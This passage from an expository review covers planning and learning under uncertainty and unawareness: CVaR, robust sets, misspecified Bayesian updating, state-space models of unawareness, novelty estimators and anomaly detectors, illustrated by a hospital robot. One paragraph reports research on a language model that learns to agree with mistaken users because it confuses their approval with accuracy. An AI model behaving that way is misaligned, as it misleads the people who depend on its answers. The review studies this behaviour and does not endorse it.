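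Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, then found an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is best at every level of caution. They advise designers to decide how cautious the agent should be and train a policy for that level.

### Ranges and sets of probabilities

In robust optimisation, an agent can plan against an imagined adversary without using probabilities. Each uncertain quantity has a range, the adversary picks the values worst for the agent, and the agent picks the action whose worst result is least bad. Suppose a robot can take a route through five corridors, which normally takes 10 minutes but could take up to 3 minutes longer for each corridor, or a route by lift, which always takes 18. The corridor route takes 25 minutes at worst, so the robot always takes the lift, even if all five corridors are hardly ever at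 their slowest on the same trip.

Setting a budget for the total delay also helps here. If the budget is 6 minutes, the corridors take at most 16 minutes, so the robot uses them. They remain the better choice for any budget below 8 minutes. Dietterich suggests solving the problem for a series of budgets, so that designers can see how much performance they give up for each degree of protection.

An agent that knows something about the probabilities, but not their exact values, can work with a set of possible values. The robot has no logs for the hospital's new wing, but its designers may still be confident that a corridor there, with the same travel times as corridor A, is congested between 20% and 50% of the time. Its average travel time is then between 5.2 and 7 minutes. If the robot follows a worst-case rule, it compares 7 minutes with the 6 minutes of a reliable alternative and picks the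 alternative, much as the people in Ellsberg's experiment avoided bets with unknown odds.

If the true figure is 20%, that choice wastes 0.8 minutes per trip. This may continue indefinitely, because a robot that never enters the corridor collects no records that could narrow the range.

The results depend heavily on the choice of set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, describes several ways to construct one. One method includes an estimated distribution and every distribution sufficiently similar to it. Another includes all distributions with a known mean and a known range of outcomes. For models with many variables, credal networks store sets of probabilities compactly, but exact calculation with them is generally intractable.

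### Where the list of outcomes ends

The methods so far assume that the model contains whatever might go wrong. Suppose the cleaners have just polished corridor A on a quarter of the robot's trips, and the robot's wheels then slip so much that the trip takes 10 minutes with or without a crowd. The corridor's true average is 0.75 × 5.8 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.85 minutes. The robot should take B, but its model doesn't include the polish, so it still expects A to average 5.8 minutes and takes A.

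The robot can't calculate the value of checking the floor, because it would have to find the best corridor for each possible floor condition, and its model doesn't include floor conditions. If a cleaner sent it a message about fresh polish, the message wouldn't change its probabilities, and therefore wouldn't change its choices, so the robot would assign the message no value.

Someone who knows about the polish can calculate how much time the robot loses by not knowing about it. If the robot knew how often the floor was polished but not when, it would switch to corridor B and save 0.85 minutes per trip. If it could also consult the cleaning rota and avoid A only when the floor was polished, its average would fall from 6 to 5.85 minutes, a further saving of 0.15. Most of the gain comes from learning that the floor might be polished. Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value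 of awareness*, defines a value for becoming aware of a possibility and proves that, for a broad class of choices, this value and the value of information add up to a constant.

An omission can also make other information harmful. Cleaners prefer to polish empty corridors. If half of the trips through corridor A when it is clear were on fresh polish, trips through a clear A would average 7 minutes instead of the 4 that the robot expects. A robot that would otherwise have taken B would then lose a minute, on average, whenever the camera showed that A was clear. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, reaches a similar result with a different kind of error. His agent has correct probabilities for everything it is aware of, but it misinterprets changes in its own awareness, and extra information can leave it worse off.

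Making an agent more cautious doesn't add the missing outcome to its model. The adversary in the CVaR theorem multiplies probabilities, so, as Godbout and Durand point out, it affects only events whose probability is above zero. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a later survey with the same title as the review, distinguishes a restricted kind of set of probabilities from a standard one. In the restricted kind, every member of the set gives zero probability to any event that has zero probability in the original estimate. The standard kind can include distributions that make such an event possible, provided it is on a fixed list of outcomes. A robot that used the standard kind could guard against a blocked corridor that it had wrongly ruled out, but not against polish, which was never on the list.

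### Growing surer of a wrong answer

More data may not correct the model either. Suppose the robot is no longer sure how often corridor A is congested and starts with two equally likely candidates, 30% and 60%. It records only whether each trip was slow. Crowds fill the corridor 30% of the time, but a quarter of trips are on fresh polish, which also slows the robot, so the share of slow trips is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 47.5%.

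Each slow trip doubles the odds in favour of the 60% candidate, because 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Each fast trip multiplies those odds by 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. After 40 trips, 19 of them slow, the robot gives the 60% candidate a probability of about 80%. After 200 trips, 95 of them slow, the odds are about 1,200 to 1 and the probability is 99.9%. The robot has almost ruled out the 30% candidate, even though that candidate was exactly right about the crowds.

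Statisticians measure how badly a candidate fits reality by its Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible observation, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its true probability to the probability the candidate gives it. They then average these logarithms, weighting each by the observation's true probability. A perfect candidate scores zero. The 30% candidate scores 0.067 and the 60% candidate 0.032, so both are wrong, but the 60% candidate fits better.

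Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is incorrect, the posterior (the probabilities after updating) becomes confined to a particular set of candidates as data accumulate, and this set need not include the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for much richer models that the posterior gathers around the candidates with the smallest divergence from the truth.

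Berk also found that the posterior may never settle. If half of all trips were slow and the robot's candidates were 40% and 60%, the two would be equally wrong. Each slow trip would multiply the odds in favor of 60% by 1.5 and each fast trip would divide them by 1.5, so the odds would keep rising and falling at random. A run of 100 trips with 55 slow ones would make the robot about 98% sure of 60%, and a later run could make it just as sure of 40%.

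The robot's confidence would be no less misleading with a longer list of candidate rates. If it could consider every rate from 0 to 100%, it would settle on 47.5% and predict the number of slow trips accurately, but it would still attribute all of them to crowds.

The robot's own choices can then preserve the error. If it thinks corridor A is congested 60% of the time, it expects an average of 7.6 minutes there and switches to B. B is the better choice while the polishing continues, although the robot chooses it for the wrong reason. But while it takes B, it gathers no evidence about A. If the hospital later changed to a non-slip finish, A's average would fall to 5.8 minutes and the robot would keep taking B.

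In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the economists Esponda and Pouzo's theory of such loops to AI systems. In this theory, a behaviour is in equilibrium if it produces data that lead the agent to beliefs that justify the behaviour. Taking corridor B meets this definition, but taking A does not, because the data from trips through A lead the robot to stop taking it. In one of the paper's main examples, a language model that cannot distinguish users' approval from accuracy can develop a stable habit of agreeing with mistaken users. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models match the theory's predictions. The theorem that connects learning to these equilibria assumes that the agent updates its beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way and acts on them, and similar behaviour in a language model doesn't show that the model does this.

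### When caution also covers an omission

Caution about the risks in a model sometimes also protects against risks the model leaves out. Chow and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a vehicle crossing a grid of 3,312 positions with 80 obstacles. On each move, the vehicle had a 5% chance of going to a random neighbouring position. They computed two policies on the original map, one to minimise average cost and the other to minimise CVaR at 11%. They ran each policy 400 times on maps where every obstacle had a 50% chance of being moved by one position. The average-cost policy failed on more than 120 runs and the CVaR policy on 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was about 4% higher.

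The theorem does not explain this result, because neither policy's model allowed for moving obstacles, and no multiplier can turn a free position into an obstacle. The cautious policy kept its distance from obstacles because the vehicle might slip sideways, and the same distance protected it when the map was wrong. That distance would not have helped if an obstacle had appeared far from any on the map.

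The robot can be lucky in the same way. If it minimises CVaR at 10%, it takes corridor B to avoid crowds and so also avoids the polish in corridor A. But if the cleaners polish B instead, its caution sends it onto the slippery floor every time. The model gives B a single outcome with probability 1, so the adversary has no other outcome to shift probability towards, and B looks equally safe at every level of caution.

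The harm must also be of a kind that the model includes. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst outcome with nonzero probability in the model, which for this robot is a ten-minute trip. If the robot can slip, tip over and smash a blood sample, but the model omits that accident, the calculation will leave it out even if the adversary has an unlimited budget.

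## Allowing for possibilities the agent has not conceived

When an agent updates its probabilities, a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. Designers can avoid this by giving every possibility in the model at least a small probability, but they can't do this for a possibility the model leaves out, because there is nothing in the model to assign the probability to.

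The hospital robot could perhaps set aside 2% of its probability for "something not on my list". But economists have long disagreed about whether standard models can describe an agent that hasn't conceived of some possibilities.

### The theorem of 1998

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states. An event is the set of states in which some statement is true, and an agent knows an event if it contains every state the agent considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that no such model can usefully represent unawareness if unawareness has three properties that seem hard to deny.

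Earlier writers had hoped for a better result, because an agent in these models can fail to know something without knowing that it fails to know it. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story. The dog barks if a man breaks into the house at night, and the cat howls if a strange dog gets in. Watson understands either noise but draws no conclusion from silence, so on a quiet night he still considers it possible that there is a human intruder, a strange dog or no intruder. He doesn't know that there is a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he hasn't ruled out the state in which there is one and he knows it.

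This looks like unawareness, but it has the odd consequence that Watson is aware of his own unawareness. In the model, he is unaware of a human intruder on quiet nights and no others, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "the night is quiet". The model counts him as aware of that event.

The three conditions rule out such cases. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who is having a house built and has never considered that city regulations might forbid the driveway. The condition they call plausibility implies that he doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and doesn't know that he doesn't know. KU introspection implies that he never knows he is unaware of this particular rule, since knowing that would make him aware of it. AU introspection implies that he is also unaware that he might be unaware of the rule.

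The simplest version of the proof adds necessitation, the assumption that an agent knows anything that is true in every state, such as "the rules forbid the driveway or they don't". Suppose that in some state an agent is unaware of an event E.

1. By AU introspection, the agent is also unaware of the event "the agent is unaware of E".
2. By plausibility, the agent therefore doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of E.
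3. By KU introspection, the agent never knows that it is unaware of E. The statement "the agent doesn't know that it is unaware of E" is therefore true in every state.
4. By necessitation, the agent must know that statement. But step 2 established that it does not.

The contradiction means that the agent can't be unaware of anything. Schipper (2014) condenses the proof into one line in *Unawareness*, a survey of the field: U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅. Here U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, K means "knows", ¬ means "not", Ω is the set of all states and ∅ is the empty set.

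Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. Dekel and colleagues replace it with monotonicity, the assumption that an agent who knows something also knows whatever follows from it. Every event implies the event that is true in all states, so an agent that doesn't know that event can't know any other. An agent that is unaware of even one event therefore knows nothing.

They found a model without either assumption in which an agent is unaware of some events but knows others. However, this model violates the much weaker requirement that an agent who is aware of a statement should know obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself. If this requirement and the three conditions all hold, an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

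Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using a state as both the analyst's complete description of how the world might be and the agent's own picture of it. If the agent is unaware of something, its picture should be less complete than the analyst's.

### Linked spaces and a defence of the standard model

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) assigns the two roles to different states. Its model contains several state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others, and links each state in a richer space to its simplified version in a poorer one.

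For the hospital robot, the poorer space could have three states, in which the corridor is clear, busy or blocked. The richer space also describes the floor as polished or dry, so it has six. "Busy and polished" and "busy and dry" both link to "busy" in the poorer space. When the real situation is "busy and polished", the only states the robot considers possible are the three in the poorer space. "The floor is polished" is true in three of the richer states and false in the other three, but it is neither true nor false in the poorer space, so the robot is unaware of it.

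The proof of the 1998 theorem then fails at the third step. The statement that the robot doesn't know of its own unawareness is true in every state that can describe the floor, but not in the poorer space, so necessitation no longer requires the robot to know it. Heifetz and colleagues prove that their model satisfies all three conditions and several others, while still allowing the agent to be unaware of some things and know others.

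The model can also represent what one agent believes about another's gaps. In an example that Schipper's survey uses to compare models, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share knows of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20. A potential buyer knows of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's event, and each knows that the other hasn't thought of his. From the owner's point of view, the buyer reasons in a space of possibilities that includes neither event, because the owner can't attribute to the buyer an idea that the owner himself hasn't had.

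Only someone with the richer vocabulary can write down the whole structure. A cleaning robot that knew about the polish could use the structure to predict where the delivery robot will go. The delivery robot's part of the structure contains only the three congestion states, and nothing in them indicates that a richer space exists.

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the theorem doesn't rule out standard models. Its proof requires the three conditions to hold in every state, but some states belong to a model only because an agent can't rule them out. For example, a model of rational traders who doubt one another's rationality has to include states in which the traders are irrational, even if the economist using it doesn't predict that any of them will be. Fritz and Lederman think the conditions need to hold only in states that represent situations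 the model is meant to describe.

They construct a model with three states. In the real state, all the conditions hold and the agent is unaware of something. In another state, the agent knows exactly what it is unaware of. That state serves only to specify what the agent in the real state can't exclude, so it doesn't matter that it would be absurd as a description of a real agent.

Fritz and Lederman then found another obstacle. Their result assumes that an agent aware of "p and q" is also aware of both p and q, and that an agent aware of "not p" is also aware of p. In a standard model, an agent that is aware of anything is then aware of everything, even if these two assumptions hold only in real states. This happens because a standard model treats statements that are true in the same states as the same event. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is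 no black hole" are both true in no state, so the model treats them as the same event. An agent that could conceive of the contradiction about sheep would therefore have to be able to conceive of black holes.

Fritz and Lederman reply by distinguishing three senses of awareness: attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. They reject the assumption about "and" for attention and concepts but allow that it may hold for processing sentences. In their view, an agent can conceive of the contradictory event without the concept of a black hole. Readers who find that strange may prefer linked spaces, which distinguish contradictions expressed in different vocabularies.

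In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) defends the standard model by revising necessitation, arguing that an unaware agent's knowledge violates it anyway. Since monotonicity leads to a similar result without necessitation, a successful defence must also address monotonicity.

The two replies suit different kinds of omission. Linked spaces suit a robot that has no variable for the floor, while Fritz and Lederman's notion of attention suits a robot that has the cleaning rota in memory but whose planner does not use it. Neither gives the robot a probability to use.

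### The catch-all hypothesis

An agent may know that it has overlooked some possibility, even though it can't know which one. Dekel and colleagues consider this quite plausible, and Fritz and Lederman describe a model in which it happens. The simplest way to turn such knowledge into a probability is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that something not on the agent's list is true.

Suppose the robot gives the catch-all a probability of 5% and scales down the rest, so that the corridor has a 57% chance of being clear, 28.5% of being busy and 9.5% of being blocked. As before, slow trips happen 10% of the time in clear corridors, 60% in busy ones and 90% in blocked ones. The robot then makes a slow trip. To update the catch-all, it needs to know how often trips are slow when something not on its list is true. The catch-all doesn't specify this, so the robot has to invent a number. The probability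 of the catch-all falls to 1.6% if the robot chooses 10% and rises to 12.6% if it chooses 90%, so the same slow trip can count for or against the catch-all.

If an engineer tries to be neutral by making all results equally likely under the catch-all, the catch-all's updated probability depends on how the engineer labels the data. If the robot records trips as fast or slow, a slow trip has a chance of one half under the catch-all, and observing one raises the catch-all's probability to 7.4%. If the robot divides slow trips into slow and very slow, each of the three results has a chance of one third, so a delay of either kind has a chance of two thirds. Learning that a trip was delayed then raises the catch-all's probability to 9.6%.

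No trip time could refute the catch-all because, unlike a definite hypothesis, it makes no prediction that could turn out to be false. The catch-all also doesn't affect the relative odds of the hypotheses on the robot's list, so the robot can still compare them. After the slow trip, "busy" is three times as probable as "clear", whatever number the engineer invents for the catch-all. But this comparison only identifies the best explanation on the list, which may still be wrong.

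### Why people make the catch-all too small

Designers who choose the size of a catch-all by judgment will probably make it too small. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to estimate how many cases of a car failing to start had each kind of cause. They presented the causes in a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways something can go wrong into branches. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine faults and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems".

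People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting system, ignition and vandalism together. To agree with them, people who saw a tree without those three branches should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14%. In another version, which left out the battery, fuel system and other engine faults, the figure should have been 61% but was 23%. Experienced mechanics also gave the category only roughly half of what they should have.

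Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people don't allow enough for branches missing from a fault tree: they judge causes by how easily they come to mind, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and they trust the tree to be complete. Ease of recall was a broad source of error, and uncertainty about the branches added to it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but still didn't adjust completely for the missing branches.

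The missing branches in these experiments were ordinary faults that mechanics often repair. The results therefore measure how well people allow for familiar causes that a list omits, rather than causes that nobody has discovered. A comparable experiment on undiscovered causes would be impossible, because no one could draw the full tree. But people who assign too little probability to a flat battery when the list omits it probably also assign too little to causes they have never heard of.

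### Estimating the chance of something new

An agent with a record of past surprises can estimate the chance of another without relying on the possibilities it can think of. Suppose the hospital's engineers have sorted 200 robot failures by kind, and eight kinds have happened exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the total number of failures, which is 8/200, or 0.04. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

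The estimate works by treating the next failure as if it were one removed at random from the log. The removed failure would be new to an engineer who had seen the other 199 only if its kind was one of the eight that occurred once. The chance of that is 8 in 200.

Under a rule that Warren Ewens introduced in population genetics in 1972, the chance that the next observation is new depends only on the number of observations so far, n, and a number θ that expresses how readily the agent expects novelty at the start. The chance is θ / (n + θ). Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, explains rules of this type with an imaginary urn. At first the urn contains only a black ball of weight θ, which stands for novelty. When the agent draws the black ball, it returns the ball and adds one of a new colour with weight 1. When it draws a coloured ball, it returns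 the ball and adds another of the same colour, also with weight 1. After n draws, the coloured balls weigh n in total and the black ball still weighs θ. Since the chance of drawing a ball is proportional to its weight, the chance that the next draw is black is θ / (n + θ).

Augustus De Morgan's 1838 rule is the special case in which θ = 1. For the hospital's log, it gives 1/201, or about 0.5%. To match the Good–Turing estimate of 4%, θ would have to be about 8.3.

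Schipper shows how such a number can represent a person's beliefs about things the person can't describe. The agent labels each kind of failure by when it first appears, so it can consider events such as "the third failure will be of the same kind as the first" before it has seen any failures. If a person's choices meet certain conditions that Schipper identifies, the person acts as if they followed the rule, and an observer can work out θ from those choices. The conditions don't determine what θ should be for a hospital robot.

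The two estimates can differ widely. De Morgan's rule would give a 0.5% chance that the next failure is of a new kind, whether the 200 failures were all of different kinds or all of one kind. Good–Turing would give 100% in the first case and zero, which is surely too confident, in the second.

A later version by Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell adds a second parameter, α, and takes account of the number of kinds that have appeared, k. The chance of a new kind is then (αk + θ) / (n + θ). With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, this chance is about 50% if all 200 failures were of different kinds and 0.7% if all were of the same kind.

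Both methods assume that the future will resemble the log. Good–Turing treats failures as independent draws from a fixed mixture of kinds. Ewens's rule assumes that the order of events doesn't matter, so that a new kind followed by a repeat is as likely as the reverse. These assumptions are no longer reasonable once the hospital opens a new wing or updates the robot's software.

Both methods also require someone to recognize when a failure is of a new kind. If the robot logs every slip on floor polish as a delay caused by crowds, neither method can count slipping as a kind of failure. The estimates are therefore more useful when engineers have investigated the failures than when the robot has diagnosed them itself.

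The estimates also do not measure how bad a new failure will be, because they only count kinds of failure. Suppose the robot fails on one trip in 100, and 4% of its failures are of a new kind, so a new kind appears about once in 2,500 trips. If the new failure costs £20 to deal with, the expected cost is less than a penny per trip, but if it costs £50,000, the expected cost is £20 per trip. The log would be the same in both cases until the failure happened. Engineers could estimate the cost by averaging what past kinds of failure cost when they first appeared, but an average from a few dozen cases could easily miss a rare disaster.

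### Putting a value on an undescribed outcome

To calculate expected utility, an agent needs a value for every outcome, including the ones it can't describe. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a single outcome, x, that means "none of the above". In the paper's example, a patient can take either of two medicines. Each may succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody has thought of. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 states. Four fully describe the results of both medicines, and the other five include at least one x.

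Karni and Vierø infer values from choices, as Savage did, so they need bets that someone could settle. A bet can pay x, "whatever new effect turns up", in any of the five states where one does, but not in the state where both medicines succeed, because no new effect appears there. If a person's preferences among bets satisfy certain axioms, they determine a probability for each state and a value for x, which Karni and Vierø call the utility of the unknown. When they compare two people, a lower value represents more fear of the unknown and a higher value more excitement about it.

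The same idea applies to the robot's choice of corridor. In its original model, corridor A takes 5.8 minutes on average and corridor B always takes 6. Suppose the robot now gives A a 4% chance of an outcome it can't describe, and treats that outcome as being as bad as a trip of u minutes. A then counts as 0.96 × 5.8 + 0.04u minutes, so the robot prefers A if u is below 10.8 and B if u is above 10.8.

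That calculation gives B no chance of an undescribed outcome. If B also has a 4% chance of one, it counts as 0.96 × 6 + 0.04u minutes. The term 0.04u is the same for both corridors, so the robot prefers A however bad it considers the unknown. Wariness of the unknown can change this choice only if the robot also has some reason to think that one corridor is more likely to surprise it than the other, such as having used one far more often.

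A person's choices may reveal their attitude to the unknown, but the robot has no such attitude until a designer chooses u, and the theory includes no recommended value. The theory also applies the same u to every outcome the agent hasn't conceived, from a scratched wheel to a smashed blood sample. It does allow a discovery to make the agent expect either more surprises or fewer, whereas under Ewens's rule every observation makes novelty less likely. Karni and Vierø left the anticipation of new actions for later work.

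### Whether a broad enough prior removes the problem

Some people would object that all these methods start from a model that is too small. If an agent's prior (its probabilities before any evidence) covered every possible hypothesis, every unknown unknown would be a known unknown with a low probability.

Ray Solomonoff developed the most ambitious such prior in the 1960s. It assigns weight to every computer program that could generate the agent's observations, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. No computable pattern starts with a probability of zero. If the agent's observations follow computable probabilities, its predictions eventually approach those probabilities.

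This is a strong mathematical result, but "eventually" may mean a long time. For yes-or-no observations, the total expected squared error over an unlimited sequence is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 350. The squared error on one prediction is at most 1, so the guarantee does not rule out hundreds of confident mistakes, and a single one could lead a hospital robot to destroy a sample.

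No computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs eventually produce the observations and which run forever without producing them. Limiting the programs to at most 100 bits would still leave about 2.5 × 10³⁰ of them, and a machine that tested a billion per second would need about 80 trillion years. Any practical version has to leave out most programs or stop them early, so it also omits possibilities. Even the ideal version covers only computable environments, which generally excludes a building containing a second robot with the same uncomputable predictor.

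Infinite mixture models are more practical because computers can approximate them well enough to use. They sort observations into clusters without limiting the number of clusters. In the most common kind, the Dirichlet process mixture, the next observation has a prior probability of θ / (n + θ) of starting a new cluster, as in Ewens's rule.

But a mixture can find new clusters only in the data it receives. In the running example, a trip on polish and a trip through a crowd both take 10 minutes. If the robot records only trip times, they will share a cluster however many trips it makes. Solomonoff's prior has the same limitation. It can predict the pattern of trip times as well as the data allow, but it can't infer the condition of the floor if the data contain no information about it.

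Suppose the robot also records how fast its wheels turn, so that slips form a separate cluster. The mixture will assign the cluster a number and a set of typical readings, but without further information the robot can't tell whether the cause is polish, a worn tyre or a faulty sensor, and each calls for a different response. A program in Solomonoff's mixture might predict the same readings perfectly without containing any part that corresponds to the floor.

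The claim is therefore right about an ideal predictor with unlimited computation and adequate data. It is much weaker for an agent that has to act, because a decision depends on what would happen if the agent did something different. For example, a robot that knows the floor is polished can ask a cleaner when it will be dry, which it could not do if it knew only that it was in "cluster 3".

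## Detecting that the model no longer fits

An agent that can't represent a polished floor may still detect that its observations don't fit its model. When the hospital robot updated its beliefs after a slow trip, it divided three numbers by their sum, 0.33. That sum is the probability the model assigned to a slow trip before it happened. Updating uses the sum only to make the new probabilities add up to 1, but the sum also measures how well the model as a whole predicted the trip.

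A detector turns a measure like this into an anomaly score and flags any observation whose score exceeds a threshold. Designers can set the threshold using observations that they believe to be ordinary. If 99% of ordinary scores fall below it, the detector will flag about 1% of ordinary cases (its false alarm rate) for as long as ordinary cases stay the same. The share of novel cases that the detector misses is much harder to control. Dietterich (2021) points out in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* that designers have no labelled examples of unknown classes from which to calculate it.

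### Surprise

The most direct score is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave an observation. With logarithms to base 2, each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprise. A slow trip scores −log₂ 0.33, or about 1.6 bits, while an event with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10 bits. A single slow trip on polish is unremarkable because the model predicts that a third of trips will be slow. Ten slow trips in a row score 16 bits if the model treats trips as independent, compared with an average of about 9 bits for ten trips. But if the robot is also learning how often its corridors are busy, it will raise its estimate until slow trips are no longer surprising.

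High surprise may only mean that a rare event the model already includes, such as a fire alarm, has happened. Low surprise can be more misleading, because a fault may produce the most ordinary reading. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studied weather stations whose rain gauges become blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge reads zero, which is also the most common correct reading in most places, so each zero is unsurprising by itself, however long the blockage lasts.

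A zero reading from a rain gauge is more informative when it's raining at nearby stations. Tematelewo compared four methods that check each gauge against its neighbours, using rainfall records from Oklahoma and Africa with simulated blockages. The methods were good at finding isolated faults but did poorly on large clusters of blocked gauges, such as a dust storm might cause. Blocked neighbours also report zero, so the false readings look consistent. Two new methods that assessed all the stations together did better on clusters.

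### Distance and confidence

Many image classifiers calculate only the probability of each class given the image, not the probability of the image itself, so their designers need other anomaly scores.

One way to detect a poor fit is to measure the distance from a new case to the nearest training example, or the average distance to several of the nearest. The local outlier factor also accounts for examples being sparser in some regions than others. It divides the case's average distance to its neighbours by their average distance to their own neighbours. A case 3 units from neighbours that are 1 unit apart scores 3, but it scores 1 if the neighbours are also 3 units apart.

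An isolation forest uses random splits instead of distances. It picks a feature and a cut-off at random, divides the training examples at that point, and keeps dividing each part until every example is alone. It repeats this many times. Outliers tend to be isolated after fewer splits, so the fewer splits a case takes, the higher its anomaly score.

Another approach uses the classifier's confidence. A neural network typically calculates a number ℓₖ, called a logit, for each class k, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). A detector can flag an image if its highest probability is low or if its highest logit is low. These rules can disagree, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, an image with logits of 10, 5 and 5 and an image with logits of 4, −1 and −1 both get a probability of 98.7% for the first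 class. The second image has much less support for every class, but only the rule that uses logits can distinguish it from the first.

### Changes that build up gradually

A detector that judges each observation separately can miss a small but lasting change. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, that adds up small deviations until they become convincing. A common version for detecting an increase is:

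Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − a)

Here xₜ is the latest measurement, μ is its expected value, and a is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The sum, S, starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long run of good readings can't offset later bad ones. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h.

Suppose a ramp normally takes the robot 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, and the cleaners switch to a polish that leaves slightly more wax each night. The engineers set a at 2 seconds and h at 20. Each trip then adds its time minus 62 seconds to the sum:

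| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 61 | 58 | 63 | 60 | 65 | 64 | 67 | 63 | 66 | 68 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 21 |

The alarm sounds on the tenth trip. A detector that flagged only trips longer than 72 seconds, three standard deviations above the mean, would have flagged none of them.

If trip times follow a normal distribution, the cumulative sum gives a false alarm about once in 930 ordinary trips and takes about 10 trips, on average, to detect a lasting slowdown of 4 seconds. The 72-second limit gives a false alarm about once in 740 trips but takes about 44 to detect the same slowdown. Raising h to 24 would reduce false alarms to about once in 2,600 trips and add about two trips to the delay. The engineers must also keep μ fixed, because if they re-estimate it every week from recent trips,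 it will rise as the wax builds up.

Dietterich describes another standard method, which compares the latest batch of observations with the batch before it. It can detect changes in the whole distribution as well as in the average, but it has to wait for the new batch to fill up. It can also miss a slow drift, because two consecutive batches may differ very little even when both are far from the original conditions.

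The acceptable delay depends on the consequences of a false alarm. The operators of Tematelewo's weather stations want to find a blocked gauge before they lose much data, but each alarm may mean sending a technician to a remote site. They can combine several days of readings before deciding. A robot approaching a staircase can't wait that long, so it needs a detector that works on single observations.

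### How well detectors recognise new categories

Early results with single observations were poor. The stream-insect classifier had to assign every image to one of its 54 groups, even a picture of a leaf, so Dietterich's team tried rejecting images when the classifier had low confidence. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it rejected more than 20% of familiar insects as novel and accepted more than 20% of novel items as familiar.

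Dietterich also reports that his group trained an isolation forest on the printed letters A and B and tested whether it could recognise C to Z as novel. To miss fewer than 5% of the novel letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

Researchers often summarise such results with the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random novel case a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) uses it to compare detectors on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. The network learned 80 of the classes, and the other 20 served as novel cases. Averaged over five random choices of classes, the AUROC was 0.72 for the highest logit and 0.68 for the highest probability. The distance methods, which worked on the network's internal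 features, were close to guessing, with 0.51 for the isolation forest and 0.44 for the local outlier factor.

To find out whether the scores or the features were at fault, Garrepalli trained an "oracle" detector on the same features, using labelled examples of the novel classes, which no real detector would have. The oracle reached about 0.80, so the features contained information that the highest logit didn't use. When the network had also learned the novel classes, the oracle reached 0.82.

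The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, a simpler collection with six familiar and four novel classes. The highest logit scored 0.78, an oracle using ordinary features 0.91, and an oracle using features learned from all ten classes 0.99. The photographs therefore contained nearly all the information needed to separate the classes, but a network trained only on the familiar ones lost some of it. The oracle scores only estimate the best possible performance, because a different kind of oracle might extract more from the same features.

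Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a strong correlation between how accurately a network classifies images from familiar classes and how well it detects images that belong to none of them. By training the classifier more carefully, they made its highest logit competitive with the best specialised methods as a test for novelty.

Results still depend heavily on which novelties researchers choose. Many tests take familiar images from one collection and novel images from another. These tests are easy to run because researchers can download a trained network and try it on new data, but Dietterich (2021) considers new categories within the same setting much more relevant to real use. Garrepalli suggests that tests across collections may also be easier to pass, since the images may differ in lighting or processing as well as in content.

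In his 2024 review, Dietterich gave a range of 0.73 to 0.91 for the AUROC of detecting novel images by their highest logit. Even at 0.91, a randomly chosen novel image would score as more familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one 9% of the time. He expected foundation models to help because they learn features from far more of the world, so newer systems may do better than these figures. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe detection as working reasonably well in practice, but attribute this partly to favourable properties of the benchmarks.

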